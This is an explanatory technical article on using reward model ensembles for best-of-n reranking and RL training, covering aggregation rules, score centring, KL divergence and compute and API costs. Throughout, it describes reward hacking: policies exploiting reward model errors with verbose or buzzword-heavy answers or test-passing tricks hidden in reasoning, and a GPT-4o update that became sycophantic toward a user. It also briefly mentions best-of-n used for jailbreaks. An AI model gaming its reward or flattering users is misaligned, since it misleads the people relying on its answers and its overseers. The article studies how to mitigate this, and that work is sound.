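# Using reward model ensembles at inference or in training: access needs and compute costs

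## Reward models, reward hacking and how an ensemble scores a response

A reward model is a neural network trained on human or AI judgements to give a language model's responses a numerical score. Developers use these scores to steer the language model, called the policy. Every reward model makes mistakes, and optimizing for its score tends to exploit them. A reward model ensemble partly defends against this. Several reward models, called members, score the same response, and a formula combines their scores, so a response that only one member scores too highly is less likely to get a high combined score.

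A reward model ensemble can be used for reranking or for reinforcement learning. In reranking, also called best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the ensemble scores them all, and the user receives the top one. The policy does not change, so reranking needs only sampling access, the ability to send prompts and receive responses. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble sets the reward for each response the policy writes during training (a rollout), and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. That takes training-loop access, meaning control over the reward each rollout receives and over the update that follows. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used the same ensembles for both in *Helping or Herding?*. The scoring step is the same in both, but access and compute determine which use is open to a given person and how much it costs.

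### From pairwise preferences to a score

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts scores into a prediction of that choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict a coin flip, and a lead of two points predicts an 88% chance of winning. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, sets out the usual procedure. The developer takes a pretrained language model and adds a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Each training step scores the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ and computes

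loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training usually makes only one pass through the data, because further passes risk overfitting.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so training gives a single score, such as 3, no meaning on its own. This is harmless when one model ranks all the responses, but it causes problems when scores from several models are combined in one formula.

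### Reward hacking, overoptimization and KL divergence

Reward models learn from preference data that are noisy and cover only a small part of what a policy can write. Annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, according to studies cited in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting the reward model's resulting errors, without the quality the score is meant to measure. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes two typical forms, which are verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful and repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. In a well-known case of a flawed reward, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it affirmed a user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*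 partly blames an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality.

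Measuring reward hacking directly would take a great many human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) avoided this with a synthetic set-up that later work copied. A fixed "gold" reward model replaces the human raters and labels the preference pairs. A second reward model, the proxy, is trained on those labels, and the policy is optimized against the proxy while the experimenters track the gold score. The gold score usually rises for a while and then falls. It may not match human judgement well, since the gold model is itself a neural network and is often similar to the proxy.

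Researchers plot these curves against KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π

Divergence is measured in nats. If the new policy makes its typical responses e (about 2.7) times as likely as the old one did, the divergence is one nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 8.4 nats for 12,500. Reinforcement learning routinely produces much larger divergences. Coste and colleagues cut their plots off at 150 nats, though they estimate divergence differently there, so the two scales do not match exactly. An ensemble used in training therefore has to score responses much less like those its members learned from than an ensemble used for best-of-n does.

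Ensembles may help because reward models that are about equally accurate on ordinary data can still disagree about which of many responses is best. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out preference pairs was at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on a summarization task and a dialogue task, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. If the models' errors differ, a response that exploits one model's error should score lower on the others.

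### The aggregation rules

Write R₁ to R_k for the scores that k members give one response. An aggregation rule turns them into a single reward, and five rules cover most of the literature:

- Mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Median: the middle score
- Minimum, or worst-case optimization: minᵢ Rᵢ
- Mean minus variance, or uncertainty-weighted optimization: mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²
- Mean minus standard deviation: mean − κ · √[(1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²]

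The variance and standard-deviation methods subtract an uncertainty penalty that grows with the members' disagreement. Coste and colleagues use the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall, so they use the mean, the median and the standard-deviation penalty.

The mean is an incautious rule because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for that response to be preferred. The minimum avoids this problem because it overrates a response only if every member does, and it has no coefficient to tune. However, a single member that underrates a good response can give it a low ensemble score.

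Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. A variance weight λ that suits one set of reward models may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another whose scores are on a different scale, while the standard deviation weight κ needs no adjustment for scale. The right size for κ is still unsettled. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking slates of items, scores each rollout by the mean minus only 0.01 standard deviations. It compares one reward model with an ensemble across the whole scoring pipeline, so the comparison doesn't show whether so small a penalty has any effect.

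The rule for combining scores can change which response ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Five ensemble members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and response B gets 2, 2, 2, 1 and 3.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | A |
| Median | 4 | 2 | A |
| Minimum | −1 | 1 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1 | 1.8 | B |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 1 | 1.37 | B |

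If A is a fluent answer with a fabricated citation, and only member 5 has learned to penalize that, then the minimum picks the right response and the mean rewards a hack. If A is excellent and member 5 scores it low only because of its formatting, the minimum rejects the better answer. The scores are the same in both cases. A penalty coefficient sets how much weight the lone low score gets. In this example, B wins once λ exceeds 0.28 or κ exceeds 0.73. At κ = 0.01, the penalty lowers A only from 3 to 2.98, so A still wins.

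### Scores without a common zero

The example assumed that a 4 from one member means the same as a 4 from another. Bradley–Terry training does not ensure this. The loss depends only on differences between scores on the same prompt, so adding any constant C(x) to all of a model's scores on prompt x leaves it unchanged. This constant can differ between members and between prompts.

Suppose training had left member 5's scores on this prompt five points higher, so that it gives A 4 and B 8. Its preference for B is as strong as before, and pairwise data fit both versions equally well. The mean rises by one point for both responses and still selects A. The minimum is now 4 for A and 1 for B, so it switches from B to A. The variance-penalized score also switches to A (4 against −0.2), because all five members now give A the same score, even though member 5 is still the only one that ranks B higher.

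This shift doesn't change which response the median selects, but some others would. If the original scores of members 1 and 2 rise by ten points and those of members 3 and 4 fall by ten, member 5's score is the median for both responses. The median then selects B, even though four of the five members prefer the other response.

When an ensemble averages its members' scores, the constants average to one number that is the same for every response to the prompt, so they don't affect the ranking. They also cancel in reinforcement learning, at least in the ideal solution. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and a constant for the prompt disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The constants do affect how the variance compares across responses, because they add twice their covariance with the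 members' scores, which differs from response to response. They also add their own variance, but this is the same for every response to the prompt and cancels.

Eisenstein and colleagues repair the problem during reward model training. They add a term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here η is a small positive number. The first part of the loss does not depend on the constant, so even a small η is enough to fix it, and the members' scores end up with roughly the same zero point. (The original paper prints the term with a plus sign inside an objective to be maximized, which would push the sums away from zero. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library TRL, gives the correct sign.) Anyone assembling an ensemble from ready-made reward models should check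 whether they were trained with this term. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* recommends a weight of 0.01 but describes the term as off by default, and a developer who trains one reward model at a time has little reason to turn it on.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that standardizing each member's scores over a whole dataset does not automatically remove offsets that vary by prompt, and that the remaining offsets inflate the measured disagreement. Scores therefore have to be centred separately for each prompt. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for rewards computed from the policies' own probabilities. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts from each member's score a baseline for that prompt, computed on data the member did not train on. Reward models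 that learn from absolute labels, such as a rating of whether one summary is factual, do not have this problem and need no adjustment.

Reward models in an ensemble can still disagree substantially after the constant offsets in their scores are removed. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring heads on one shared, frozen language model with the same preference data. The variance of the ten scores for a single response mostly lay between 3 and 14. The heads also differed substantially on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, where any constant cancels. An uncertainty penalty on properly centred scores can therefore reflect real disagreement between the heads.

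### One expression behind three of the rules

Coste and colleagues presented the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as separate options to try. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. An imaginary adversary may replace p by a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays for the change in KL divergence at a price β. The reward that counts is the worst the adversary can bring about:

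r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero shows that the best Q is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which is the original distribution tilted toward low scores. Let C be the normalizing constant, E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Then log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C, and the price the adversary pays is −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first part and leaves

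r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)] = −β log[(1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β)]

When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much, Q stays at p, and r̃ is the mean. As β shrinks toward zero the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ becomes the minimum. In between, a series expansion gives

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + terms in the skew and higher moments

For a Gaussian distribution, the higher terms vanish, leaving exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, although the two play different roles.

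The original scores from the worked example show the passage from one rule to the next, and also where the Gaussian shortcut breaks down:

| β | A, exact | B, exact | A, mean − variance/(2β) | B, mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 1.98 | 2.80 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | 1.16 | −17 | 0 |

At β = 10 the response with the higher mean gets the higher reward, and at β = 1 the one with the higher minimum does. At β = 0.1 the variance formula gives A a reward of −17, but no member scored it below −1, so no weighted average of the five scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact expression is sensitive to a single low outlier when β is small. The variance estimate is also crude, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

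The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but it does not prove that caution is correct. The same paper also gives a Bayesian derivation with no adversary, where the signs flip to give r̃ = β log E_p[exp(r/β)], so uncertainty raises the reward. The pessimism comes from assuming an adversary, which seems sensible when the policy is under optimization pressure to find errors. The formula also takes the distribution p as given, so members with mismatched constants distort it just as they distort the minimum.

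No choice of β can correct an error that all the members share. If every member overrates a response by the same amount h, each exponential shrinks by the same factor and r̃ rises by exactly h. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal such an error, because good quality and a shared mistake produce identical scores. Telling them apart requires an outside check on quality or further assumptions. Partly shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. If the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging k members reduces the error variance only as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones would. At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance as much as 1.7 independent reward models would, and twenty as much as 1.9.

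## Reranking samples at inference

Reranking puts the ensemble between the policy and the user. For each prompt, the operator

1. sends the prompt to the policy n times and collects n finished responses,
2. runs each of the k members on each response, which produces n × k scores,
3. subtracts from each member's scores that member's average over the n responses,
4. combines the k scores of each response into one reward with the aggregation rule, and
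5. returns the response with the highest reward.

Scoring 16 samples with five ensemble members produces 80 scores per prompt. The third step removes the constant offsets between members, and an operator who averages the members' scores can skip it. With only three or four samples, though, one extreme score shifts a member's average and therefore its centred scores for all the other responses. Eisenstein and colleagues drew up to 64 samples per prompt for summaries and up to 32 for dialogue, while Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500.

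### What the operator needs

To rerank samples, the operator needs the prompts, n sampled texts for each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models to score them. Reranking doesn't require training the policy or having access to its weights, token probabilities or gradients. Because the reward models read finished text, they can come from a different model family than the policy and use a different tokenizer. Someone still has to train the reward models or find existing ones, but this doesn't involve the policy.

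Commercial APIs used to make the sampling step easy by letting customers set the number of responses, often called n, and the temperature, which controls how random they are. Providers have been withdrawing both parameters. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's newer models reject n even when it equals 1. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's forum, a developer complained that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro return an error for any request with more than one candidate. Moonshot AI's *models overview* lists a maximum n of 5 for the Kimi K2 series and a fixed n of 1 for the later K2.5.

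Some model providers have also stopped letting customers set the temperature. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says customers of Claude Fable 5.2 must leave the temperature out of their requests. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the model ignores any temperature a customer sets.

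Reranking is still possible under these restrictions. The operator sends the same prompt in n separate requests, and the responses still differ as long as the provider's fixed temperature is above zero. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1.0 as the only temperature allowed for that model on Amazon's cloud, which leaves the model's probabilities unscaled. The operator can't raise the temperature to get more varied candidates. The provider also processes the prompt n times, and each request counts against the operator's rate limit.

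Current models often write long reasoning before they answer, and the operator's reward models mostly can't access it. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning but provides a summary on request, according to its *Reasoning models*. Anthropic hides or summarizes the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini returns an encrypted signature and an optional summary, which Google's *Gemini thinking* notes may be empty.

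Ensemble members trained to judge finished answers can work as before when the raw reasoning is hidden. They cannot, however, catch an answer that looks fine but rests on a guess, or on a trick that passes a test without solving the problem, if only the reasoning reveals it. A summary of the reasoning may leave that part out. Operators who run an open-weight model themselves can score the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that operators can access the raw chain of thought of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, but not that of its hosted models.

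### How far selection moves the outputs

Best-of-n changes the distribution of what users receive even though the policy stays fixed. For a given prompt, let u be the share of the policy's responses that get a lower reward than the one at hand. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n · uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which selection makes a response at u more or less likely than before. The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm:

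KL = log n + (n − 1) · average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples.

| n | KL divergence (nats), upper bound | Samples needed for one more nat | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | about 45 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | about 176 | 98.5% |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | about 34,000 | 99.99% |

Beyond the first few samples, the formula is close to log n − 1, so each additional nat requires about e (2.7) times as many samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) sets n = exp(Δ) to compare best-of-n with a reinforcement learning policy that is allowed to move Δ nats. With a budget of 20 nats, best-of-n would need 485 million samples per prompt.

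The win rate is the chance that the selected response scores higher than a fresh sample from the policy. Each of n + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh one beats the other n with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected response wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the compute and raises this ceiling by about four percentage points. The wins are measured by the ensemble's own scores, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee better answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the ceiling and finds very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence with n below 1,000.

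Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although earlier papers, including that of Coste and colleagues, treated it as exact. If a policy answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1, the most that selection can do is return 1 every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.005 nats for 16 samples and a δ of 1 in 100,000. Essays easily meet that condition. For responses that don't, such as yes-or-no answers, Beirami and colleagues offer a closer estimate, but it requires the policy's probability for the selected response. A customer of GPT-6 Astra can't get that from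 the API and has to use the bound.

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so selection can make a response at most n times as likely as it was. This limits the damage from reward hacking at small n. Suppose the policy makes a certain error once in 10,000 responses, and every ensemble member wrongly scores that error highly. With 16 samples, the error reaches the user at most 16 times in 10,000. With 12,500 samples, there is a 71% chance that at least one contains the error, and the ensemble will often select it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that accuracy fell as n rose to 512 with a single reward model, and counters this with an uncertainty score from that model.

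Blockwise best-of-n chooses among n continuations after each block of text and continues from the best one. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and divergence to ordinary best-of-n with a tenth of the n. It needs ensemble members that can score unfinished text and a policy that can continue a half-written response. The second requirement rules out some of the main hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which return an error when a request supplies the start of the answer.

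### What a reranked answer costs

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. A policy with N parameters therefore needs about 2NT operations to write a response of T tokens. In units of N × T, one plain answer costs 2 and n samples cost 2n. If each member has s times as many parameters as the policy, k members add 2nks by reading all n responses:

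cost = 2n(1 + ks)

| Set-up | Generation | Scoring | Total | Multiple of a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 samples, one member of the policy's size | 32 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| 16 samples, five members of the policy's size | 32 | 160 | 192 | 96 |
| 16 samples, five members a tenth of that size | 32 | 16 | 48 | 24 |

Scoring takes more compute than generation when ks exceeds 1. With five members, this happens when each is more than a fifth of the policy's size. Coste and colleagues used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and members of 44 million in their main experiments, so five members would add only 16% to the operations needed for generation. The formula leaves out the prompt, which the policy and every member also have to read.

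When a provider hides the policy's reasoning, generation takes a larger share of the compute because the ensemble members process only the visible tokens. If 90% of the tokens are hidden reasoning, five members of the policy's size use 16 units of compute instead of 160.

Operation counts are also an imperfect guide to money, because an operation costs more when generating tokens than when scoring them. The policy writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware has to fetch all the weights from memory and does little arithmetic with them. An ensemble member reads a finished response in a single pass, so one fetch serves every token. Generating the n samples in parallel narrows the gap, since each fetch then serves all n. API prices are also higher for writing than for reading. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs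 $8 and $40. These prices may not match the underlying costs, but if scoring were five times cheaper per operation, 16 samples with five full-size members would cost 32 times as much as a plain answer instead of 96 times.

An API customer's bill for sampling depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens and each response has 1,000. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, one response costs 3 cents and sixteen separate requests cost 48 cents. OpenAI charges less to reuse input it has recently processed. Storing the prompt costs $2.50 per million tokens and reusing it costs 10 cents per million, which brings the sixteen requests down to 20 cents if the first has stored the prompt before the others arrive.

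Long reasoning can cancel the saving. According to OpenAI, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the company bills as output although the customer never sees them. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5 describes the same billing practice. At 10,000 reasoning tokens per response, sixteen samples from GPT-6.1 Sol cost another $1.60. Operators who can wait pay less on some models. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's token rates for completion within two hours and 40% off for completion within eight. These discounts don't help a live chat, where the user already waits for the slowest of the n samples and then for the scoring. The operator can't show any text before then because the winning sample is still unknown.

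Coste and colleagues report that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time. That is 42 GPU-minutes per prompt, or 0.2 GPU-seconds per answer, for a policy that is tiny by current standards. The total includes scoring by the gold reward model, which has 7 billion parameters and needs five times as many operations per token as the policy. A deployed system has no gold model, so it would use less GPU time per answer. At the same rate, 16 samples would take about three GPU-seconds per prompt. One more nat would have raised the total to about 1,900 hours, and the team stopped at 8.4 nats because of its limited computing budget.

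### What selection cannot fix

Reranking protects only the people whose requests go through it. The weights don't change, so the policy produces bad responses as often as before. Anyone who samples it directly, through another application or from a copy of the weights, gets those responses unfiltered. They can also use best-of-n to pick out bad responses. Beirami and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that use it to jailbreak models, which means getting responses that safety training should have prevented.

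Reranking can't return a response better than the best sample. If 1% of the policy's responses to a hard question are correct, 16 samples include a correct one 15% of the time, and 64 samples include one 47% of the time. When no sample is correct, even a perfect ensemble returns a wrong answer.

An operator might try to catch these cases by returning nothing when the top score is low. This works badly for members trained on pairs, because their scores have no common zero across prompts, so a threshold that suits one prompt can be far too strict for another. Centring the scores doesn't help, since it removes the average quality of the batch along with the offsets. Members trained on absolute labels are better suited to a threshold.

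### Agents

An agent may run commands, edit files or send messages as it works through a task. To choose among 16 finished attempts, the operator has to give each attempt its own copy of the environment in the same starting state, or the attempts will interfere with one another. This is straightforward for a programming task, where the operator can make 16 copies of the code, run each attempt in its own copy, and keep the changes from the one selected. The copies cost money in addition to the tokens. OpenAI, for instance, charges for the computing time of its hosted sandboxes while an agent is active, so 16 attempts of equal length cost 16 times as much in sandbox time as one.

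In a live mailbox or a production database, the first attempt acts on the real system unless somebody builds a realistic simulation. The ensemble may later rank that attempt last, but any emails it sent will already have gone out.

Reranking actions before each step requires only one environment. The agent proposes n next actions, the ensemble members score them, and the operator executes only the winner. But scoring an action before its consequences are visible is harder than scoring a finished result, and the members must also account for a history that grows with every step. If the agent made a mistake ten steps earlier, reranking can only select among ways to continue from there.

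When an agent's proposals are reranked at every step, the KL divergence of a whole attempt is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Fifty steps with 16 proposals each allow up to 92 nats, compared with up to 1.84 for a single answer chosen from 16. The agent can therefore drift about as far as reinforcement learning takes a policy.

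## Penalizing disagreement inside reinforcement learning

Unlike reranking, reinforcement learning uses the ensemble's scores to update the policy's weights, and the updated policy then generates the next responses for the ensemble to score. An uncertainty penalty therefore affects what the policy learns to write, as well as which response scores highest.

### One training iteration

Training repeats the same steps, usually hundreds or thousands of times:

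1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes one or more rollouts for each prompt.
3. Each of the k members scores every rollout.
4. The aggregation rule combines the k scores and subtracts the uncertainty penalty.
5. A KL term charges the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting policy.
6. The trainer computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected.
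7. An optimizer updates the weights, making rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely.

An ensemble changes only the third and fourth steps. The two most common algorithms differ mainly in where the expectation in the sixth step comes from.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Coste and colleagues used, trains a critic. This is an additional network that predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far, and the advantage measures how far the outcome beat the prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. The policy writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the trainer compares each reward with the rest of the group:

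Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A variant called Dr.GRPO omits the division by the group's standard deviation. With or without that division, a penalty that falls equally on every rollout in the group cancels, so only differences in disagreement between rollouts affect training. PPO's critic has a similar effect but more slowly, because it must first learn to predict low rewards for the kinds of prompt where the ensemble members disagree about every response.

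Both algorithms limit how much one batch can change the policy. Let ρ be a rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The trainer maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the value Coste and colleagues used, the trainer gains nothing from making a good rollout more than 20% likelier before it collects new ones.

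The KL term can go in the reward or in the objective. PPO usually puts it in the reward, which becomes R − β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies this penalty token by token. GRPO, as formulated in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the KL term from the objective after computing the advantages, so the group comparison doesn't include it.

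### Which rollout the policy learns from

Pan and colleagues give an example with one reward model and no penalty. Given a request for a brief, practical tip, the policy generates four responses. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, while a short, useful one scores 8. The high score raises the group mean to 9, so the useful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. The update therefore makes the useful response less likely, even though its score was reasonable.

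This invented example shows how a variance penalty affects a group of four rollouts scored by three ensemble members. Each member's scores are centred to sum to zero over the group. The last four columns give the Dr.GRPO advantages for different penalty weights λ.

| Rollout | Scores | Mean | Variance | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 5, 5, −4 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 0.8 | −1 | −10 |
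| Good | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Mediocre | −2, −2, 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| Poor | −3, −3, 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −1.6 | −1 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the policy learns most from the hack. At λ = 0.1, the good rollout has the highest reward, so reranking would return it. Training would still make the hack more likely, because its reward is above the group average. In this group, reranking picks the good rollout once λ exceeds 0.06, but training starts to suppress the hack only once λ exceeds 0.17.

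Too large a penalty causes a different problem. At λ = 1, the hack's reward lowers the group mean so much that even the poor rollout gets a positive advantage. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then shrinks the differences among the other three, so the good rollout leads the poor one by only 0.5, compared with 1.9 without a penalty. The minimum needs no coefficient and handles this group well, giving the hack an advantage of −1.75 and the good rollout 2.25.

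In this example, centring also creates variance among the members' scores for the good, mediocre and poor rollouts, even though the members agree about the gaps between them. Each of these rollouts has a variance of 2 only because member 3's low score for the hack raises its centred scores for the others. The effect is smaller in larger groups.

### What the operator has to control

| Control | For a basic ensemble reward | For tuning one |
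|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Needed | Needed |
| Hosting of the members | Needed | Needed, with each member's scores logged |
| KL coefficient | The trainer's default may do | Needed |
| Choice of checkpoint | The last one may do | Needed |
| Power to stop and restart | A fixed number of steps may do | Needed |

The reward function has to accept the operator's own code, and that code has to be able to call the reward models in the ensemble. To centre the scores within a group, the function also has to receive all the rollouts for a prompt together. A trainer that passes rollouts one at a time is enough for averaging the models' scores, and for other ways of combining them if the models already share a zero point.

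The ensemble members can run beside the trainer or on a separate server, but training waits for their scores. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes software for training tool-using agents, advises against calling a hosted model judge for every rollout in GRPO because it adds a long delay for little gain in signal. It offers a compact text classifier for scoring inside the loop instead.

Many operators also want to reward separate goals, such as brevity or correct formatting. Adding these rewards to the ensemble as if they were members can produce a much worse policy. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B policy on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward. The policy learned to collect the easier reward and solved 22% of problems in four attempts, against 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. A disagreement penalty wouldn't be a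 sensible fix, because a long correct answer should score high on correctness and low on brevity.

The KL coefficient is the most important setting after the reward itself. Coste and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization when combined with the minimum or the variance penalty, while a single reward model needed 0.2 and lost performance. An operator who can't change an unsuitable default can still adjust λ, the weight on the uncertainty penalty, but that penalty acts only where the ensemble members disagree, while the KL term restrains all movement away from the starting policy.

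The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of penalty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter policy to summarize posts, using Dr.GRPO and one reward model. At the policy's best point during training, the gold reward model scored its summaries above human-written references 55.8% of the time, but this fell to 21.0% by the end of the run. The score the policy was optimizing kept rising, so the decline would not have shown in the reward curve, and anyone who received only the final weights would have lost most of the benefit.

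Finding that best point requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. Ono and colleagues used the gold model's win rate to select the settings for every method they compared. These settings included the KL coefficient, for which they tried six values with the smaller policies. An operator with no gold model needs human ratings or a test with known answers. Each new value of λ or β also requires another training run from the starting weights.

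Operators who control the whole training process can also retrain the ensemble members partway through. In the same summarization task, retraining the single reward model on the policy's latest outputs every 100,000 samples raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, though in only one run. Coste and colleagues kept their ensemble members fixed.

### Why training presses harder on the members

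Reranking n samples can make a response at most n times as likely. Training has no such limit because each iteration builds on the last. A response whose probability rises by 20% in each of 100 iterations becomes 83 million times as likely. The policy can therefore reach a flaw in the ensemble members that no realistic number of samples from the starting policy would expose.

Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 PPO steps, and most of their runs stayed below a divergence of 150. That figure overstates the gap between PPO and best-of-n reranking, because their formula for PPO averages half the squared log ratio between the two policies. If the ratio covers a whole response, a value of 150 corresponds to a true divergence of at most √300, or 17.3 nats. Even so, best-of-n would need about 90 million samples per prompt to reach 17.3 nats. Ono and colleagues report a divergence of about 100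 when their single-model run performed best, for summaries of no more than 53 tokens.

As training changes the policy, the reward model becomes less accurate. Ono and colleagues repeatedly compared the reward model with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses. In the Dr.GRPO runs, agreement fell toward chance level (50%) at high divergence. A reward model with one billion parameters lost accuracy substantially faster than one with 2.8 billion. These were single reward models, but the result is a reason to be wary of shrinking an ensemble's members to save compute.

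Coste and colleagues also found that disagreement among their five ensemble members, measured as variance, grew during PPO. With accurate preference labels, the variance started low and almost tripled when the policy maximized the mean reward. With 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times with the same objective. With the variance penalty (λ = 0.1), it grew by only about 20%. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly.

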